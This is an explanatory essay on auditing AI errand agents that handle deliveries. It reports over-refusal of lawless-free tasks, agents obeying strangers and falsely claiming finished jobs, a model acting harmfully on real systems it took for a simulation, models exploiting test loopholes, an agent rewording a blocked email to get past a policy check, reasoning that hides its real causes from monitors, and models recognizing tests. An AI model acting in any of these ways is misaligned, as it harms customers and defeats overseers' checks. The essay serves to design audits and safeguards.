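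When Ma and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether the harmful tasks might cause harm, the models answered yes more than 99% of the time, but many then did the tasks anyway. Ma and colleagues don't report the answers for harmless tasks, so the models may answer yes to everything. The 60 harmless tasks are also far too few to test an agent for a delivery service. GPT-5 refused five of them, or 8.3%, and at that rate it would refuse about 83,000 of a million lawful errands a day.

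Agents also have trouble judging who may give them orders. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. Others refused to fake the sender of an email and resisted manipulation. These are case studies, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

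The same agents surprised the researchers by constantly going back to their owners for detailed instructions. But they often didn't ask the important question of whether a stranger had the right to give them an order. On an errand, that stranger could be a man at the pick-up address who says the woman wants a second box delivered.

In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, the models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but they were acting on real systems. Mythos 5 had considerable evidence of this and tended to explain it away. When researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, without the work that came before it, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model evidently interpreted the evidence better when it wasn't in the middle of a task.

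Anthropic later recreated such a situation in simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 31% and 33%. The setup actively tried to provoke bad behavior, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, the finding about separate copies suggests a cheap safeguard for errands. A deployer could show the worker's message and the sender's description to a second copy of the model that has no delivery to complete, and ask whether they fit together. (This is an inference from the incidents, and nobody seems to have tried it with parcels.)

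Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests the safety of robots' models with questions about scenes and real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes training a robot's model on such questions and scoring it by its agreement with people. A later version in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) adds video and physical limits, and includes questions such as which injury is most likely in a given situation. A robot that does well on these questions might keep boiling water away from a child, but the questions cover dangers that are visible or described, so a good score is little evidence of what the robot would do with a closed box.

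### Fixed rules or trained judgment?

A fixed rule such as "ask about batteries before booking a drone" is predictable and easy to test. The deployer can also put it in the booking software instead of the model. The app then won't book a drone until the customer has answered, so training can't teach the agent to skip the question.

But people learn where a rule stops. If the agent asks questions only when the fee is over $100, a smuggler will offer $99. Models also find gaps in rules. In 42.1% of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check a violation, and in 12.7% it found a loophole.

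An agent with judgment can handle cases that no one thought to write down, such as an amplifier that weighs almost nothing. The results from Kutasov and colleagues favor teaching reasons to prepare an agent for such cases, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic is moving away from a simple list of principles. OpenAI gives general aims a narrower role, using the preamble to its Model Spec to help settle cases where the rules are ambiguous.

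Judgment is much harder to verify than a rule. A tester can check the $100 rule with one errand at $99 and one at $101, but no small set of errands covers everything an agent might have to weigh. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the main incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it couldn't.

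A sensible rule for errands would require the agent to ask the few questions that are easy to answer and dangerous to skip, and let it decide whether to ask any others. The agent could add questions to the required list but never drop one. Some customers would then have to confirm that a birthday card contains no battery, but that is a minor inconvenience if it means the agent can't reason its way out of asking when the answer matters.

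## Auditing whether the agent asks

To check an errand agent's judgment about cargo, an auditor would have to establish that the agent

- notices a red flag when there is one
- asks no more than the errand warrants, which usually means nothing
- acts on the answer
- treats similar principals alike.

No one appears to have published an audit of the questions an AI agent asks about cargo. The closest results, from tests of people at counters, suggest that asking the right question is often not enough.

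### Thermometers at the post office

In 2019, after mercury spills had shut down several mail plants, the US Postal Service banned mercury thermometers from the mail. It also added mercury to the question about hazardous contents that clerks must ask customers mailing packages. For the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Mercury Mailability Communication and Implementation* (2020), auditors then tried to mail packages of supposed mercury thermometers at 38 post offices. The packages contained no mercury. Clerks accepted 18 of them.

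| What the clerk did | Refused the package | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the question correctly | 17 | 9 |
| Asked, but left out mercury | 1 | 4 |
| Didn't ask | 2 | 5 |

Asking the right question helped. Clerks who asked it accepted 9 of 26 packages, while the others accepted 9 of 12. But half of the failures still came from clerks who had asked correctly. Many wrongly believed that mercury could be shipped by ground. Some managers also blamed the rarity of such packages and the pressure to keep the line moving.

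The Postal Service had training logs, certificates and supervisors' signatures to show that clerks had received the rule, and local managers thought headquarters had explained the change well enough. But those records could not show whether clerks were able to apply the rule.

### One red flag at a time

Every package in the post office test had the same problem, so the results don't show how clerks treat ordinary parcels. In *E-Cigarette Sales to School-Uniformed Adolescents in China*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared how sellers treated students in school uniforms and students in casual clothes. They sent students aged 18 and 19, who could legally buy e-cigarettes, to 1,089 shops and chose the clothes at random. If a seller asked, the students said they were adults but had no identity card with them.

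Sellers asked 70.9% of the students in uniform about their age, compared with 22.9% of those out of uniform. They sold to 65.0% of the students in uniform and 91.8% of the others. After controlling for other differences, the researchers found that asking about age had no clear effect on sales, while asking for an identity card had a very large effect. In nearby cigarette shops, sellers also questioned the students in uniform more often, but sold to them just as readily.

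An auditor could test an errand agent with pairs of errands that differ in one detail. If one errand pays $30 and the other pays $300, the agent should ask more about the second. The auditor can add or remove the worker's message about the weight to see whether the agent acts on new information. If only the sender's name or neighborhood differs, the agent should treat both errands the same. Software is easier to test this way than a shop, because the auditor can give each version to a fresh copy of the same model.

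An auditor needs many decoys to detect small differences in treatment. In the earlier example, a check flagged 5 percent of lawful errands from a poor neighborhood and about 0.56 percent of those from elsewhere. An auditor would need about 250 decoys of each kind for a good chance of detecting that gap.

### A record for each errand

Decoys cover only staged errands, so an auditor also needs records of real ones. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the records must show what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the policy, who was responsible, and whether anyone has altered the evidence. The paper also proves that if the log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events the log contains. For example, a log without the time at which the worker set out can't show whether the agent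 asked its questions before then.

For the amplifier errand, the record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts available | Fee of $300; handover in a parking lot; sender's description, "guitar amplifier"; worker's message at 3:42, "weighs almost nothing" |
| Red flags noted | Weight doesn't fit the description |
| Question | At 3:43, to the sender: "Could this be the wrong box?" |
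| Answer | At 3:49: "Just deliver it" |
| Decision | Delivery stopped at 3:50; worker returning the box; deployer alerted |

The software around the agent should fill in the available facts automatically, because an agent that overlooks the worker's message will also leave it out of its own notes. The auditor can find the mistake only by comparing the message with the notes. The red flags should be plain mismatches like the one in the table, not guesses about what the box contains.

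Failed attempts belong in the record too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that changes the text of an email and tries again after a policy check blocks it. A booking agent could similarly enter "household items" after a courier's form rejected "lithium battery", and the final booking would look normal.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. Better logs accept only new entries, or link each entry to the previous one with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, so that later changes can be detected. A digital signature also lets an outsider verify the log without trusting the company's own system. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to skip these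 steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building the logging and deployers responsible for configuring and protecting it.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A log may also include the agent's written reasoning, which can leave out what determined the decision. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 openly available models multiple-choice questions with hints added. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. An auditor should therefore ask for the reasoning as well as the explanation the customer received.

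Everyday decisions may be harder to audit than exam questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven models from 2025 ordinary tasks containing irrelevant details, such as a passing remark about an airline's labor practices before a flight booking. When a detail changed a model's behavior, another AI system checked the model's reasoning (or, for the Claude models, a summary of it) for signs of that detail.

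When the user told the model to act on the detail and hide it, the monitor caught the influence in 60% to 94% of cases. When the same detail was a passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task. For everyday choices such as the flight, the monitor caught 16% of cases. Adding the kind of instructions a developer might use to reduce bias lowered detection to 5%, though the remarks still influenced the choices.

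This matters most for equal treatment. An agent might question senders with foreign names more often and write each time that the fee looked high. If the deployer then told it to consider only price, weight and timing, its written reasons could improve while it still questioned those senders more often. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that misleading reasons can lead engineers to fix the wrong part of a system.

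Reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Duzan and Stickland's detection rate for everyday choices rose from 12% to 51% when acting on a detail took several steps of inference. So an agent's notes may be more reliable about how it compared a weight with an order than about how it reacted to a name. If an agent writes "probably stolen" and delivers the box anyway, the auditor has found a problem. The absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that there is no problem, so the paired errands are the better test.

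### Decoys that can't hurt anyone

A decoy has to be safe even if the agent fails the test. The supposed thermometers contained no mercury, and the students in the Chinese shops were old enough to buy. This was harder for Congress's auditors in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), because they were ordering real radioactive material. They used shell companies and forged licenses to get two American vendors to ship it, then refused the deliveries so that it went safely back. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a third order failed because the license was identified as fraudulent.

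GAO pointed out that a buyer could combine several such orders into a more dangerous quantity. Decoys for errand agents should likewise include plans split across several bookings, because an agent could pass every test that uses a single suspicious box and still miss a split plan.

A staged errand may also involve a hired worker, who shouldn't have to wonder whether the box is a bomb. The auditor should use its own people as sender, worker and recipient, and agree with the deployer beforehand on how to stop a false report from reaching the police. (These precautions are inferences from the government tests.)

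Published results for cargo are scarce. The public version of GAO's *Aviation Security* leaves out the results of the TSA's covert tests of passenger and baggage screening. Biesecker's *DHS IG Says Vulnerabilities Exist In TSA Air Cargo Screening Program* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found weaknesses in the screening of cargo for passenger planes, but that the public got only a summary. The thermometer audit is unusual in listing the result at every office.

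### What 300 clean decoys show

Suppose an agent handles all 300 decoys correctly. If its true failure rate on such errands is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 decoys and no failures, the limit is about 1 percent. One failure would raise it to about 1.6 percent.

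Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects doesn't show that a drug has none, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. At the post office, an auditor who checked only whether clerks asked the question correctly would have missed half the failures.

The 1 percent limit applies only to errands like the decoys. It also assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful for software. If an auditor makes all 300 decoys from ten scripts, and the agent always handles a given script the same way, the audit has tested only ten cases and the upper limit rises to about 26 percent. A new version of the model may behave differently, so the count should start again after an update.

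A limit of 1 percent is fairly reassuring for missed red flags, because suspicious errands are rare. It is much less reassuring for false alarms, since 1 percent of a million lawful errands is 10,000 needless questions. Getting the limit down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean decoys. For false alarms, it is easier to sample the deployer's real errands, because nearly all of them are lawful.

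### Agents that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test might be more careful than usual, as a clerk who spots a mystery shopper probably would be. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Its main score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores don't show how often a model on an errand would consider, unprompted, whether it was being tested.

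It is also unclear how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which altering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behavior, though not always in the same direction. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

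Live decoys should be harder to recognize than a benchmark, because they can use a working account, a normal fee and real addresses, and arrive among ordinary errands. The auditor can check this by mixing decoys with real errands, after removing customers' private details, and asking a separate copy of the model to pick out the decoys. A score near 0.5 would be a good sign. (Nobody seems to have done this with deliveries.)

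Even a decoy that no model can recognize may be out of date, because auditors tend to copy schemes that have already been caught, and a swindler may be using one that nobody has reported. An outside auditor should keep some decoys secret so that the developer can't train its agent on them. After every real incident, the auditor should check whether any decoy resembled what happened. If none did, the deployer can't infer anything about that kind of errand from the 1 percent limit.

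### Logs that hold private cargo

A log showing that an agent asked properly may also show that a customer was sending HIV medication. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a complete agent log a high-value target because it can contain the whole task, the reasoning and personal data. It suggests protections such as encrypting selected fields, allowing access only for particular purposes, limiting how long companies keep the data, and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person.

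For most errands, a deployer could delete the sender's own words after a set period, such as 30 days. Records of flagged errands need to be kept longer, because a fraud victim may not complain for months. But most flagged senders have done nothing wrong, so the deployer would keep the most information about people it had wrongly suspected.

The deployer could reduce the harm by encrypting those details and giving the key to someone outside the delivery business. That person would open a record only after a complaint, an accident or a court order, or as part of a small random sample. A separate log would record every opening. This would protect customers from curious employees and most hackers, but not from a court that can demand the key.

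The company can delete the details without breaking a log whose entries are linked by hashes, because it can keep the hash after erasing the text. It should add a random number to the text before computing the hash, and erase that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could compute hashes for likely contents and look for a match.

The public needs only totals, such as the share of errands that the agent questioned or declined in each district, leaving out districts where the numbers are very small. Customers could also check their own errands. Luitel suggests giving users a plain-language receipt of what an agent did. For cargo, the receipt could list what the agent asked and how it described the cargo to the courier, so a woman who never said "books" would find out that her agent used the word.

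### Who should do the auditing

| Auditor | What it can see | What it may miss | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Every order, message and complaint in its own service | How the developer trained the model | The Postal Service's own mystery shops |
| Developer | Training, and the model's behavior across versions | The deployer's records and real parcels | Laboratory tests of cargo scanners |
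| Independent evaluator | Its own decoys, and whatever the companies agree to show | Anything they withhold | The inspector general's thermometers |
| Regulator | Records it can legally demand from several companies | Problems that the records don't show | TSA inspections of airlines |

The deployer has the most information but also earns money on every completed delivery. *Promoting health in the digital environment*, a health policy paper from New Zealand, describes a similar conflict. Shops hired couriers to deliver alcohol and vaping products, and the couriers had an incentive not to check ages. Official test purchases covered walk-in shops but not online orders, so they missed these deliveries.

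A developer can test an agent on thousands of simulated errands, but good results may not hold for a deployer whose software discards workers' messages. Airport scanners have a comparable problem. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) found that the TSA had no suitable way to tell whether a scanning system met its detection standard in the field.

Regulators can require audits, as New York did when it got UPS to agree to audit suspicious shippers. They can also inspect records themselves, but an airline with perfect paperwork might still miss a bomb. HSToday reported that the TSA was therefore working toward covert cargo tests at foreign airports to measure whether its rules work.

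An independent evaluator has less reason to hide failures, but someone still has to publish the results and act on them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes how a classified inspector general's report on airport checkpoints stalled inside the Department of Homeland Security. Kristi Noem, then its secretary, had testified that the department had carried out every recommendation, but the inspector general disputed this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its findings on radioactive material in July 2022 and urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make vendors verify licenses immediately. In March 2024 the commissioners failed to agree on a rule, and two years later GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

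The deployer of an errand agent seems best placed to run frequent decoys and review real errands, with an outside evaluator running some decoys that neither the deployer nor the developer has seen. The deployer should commit in advance to publishing the failure rate and to suspending sealed-box deliveries if the rate exceeds a set limit.
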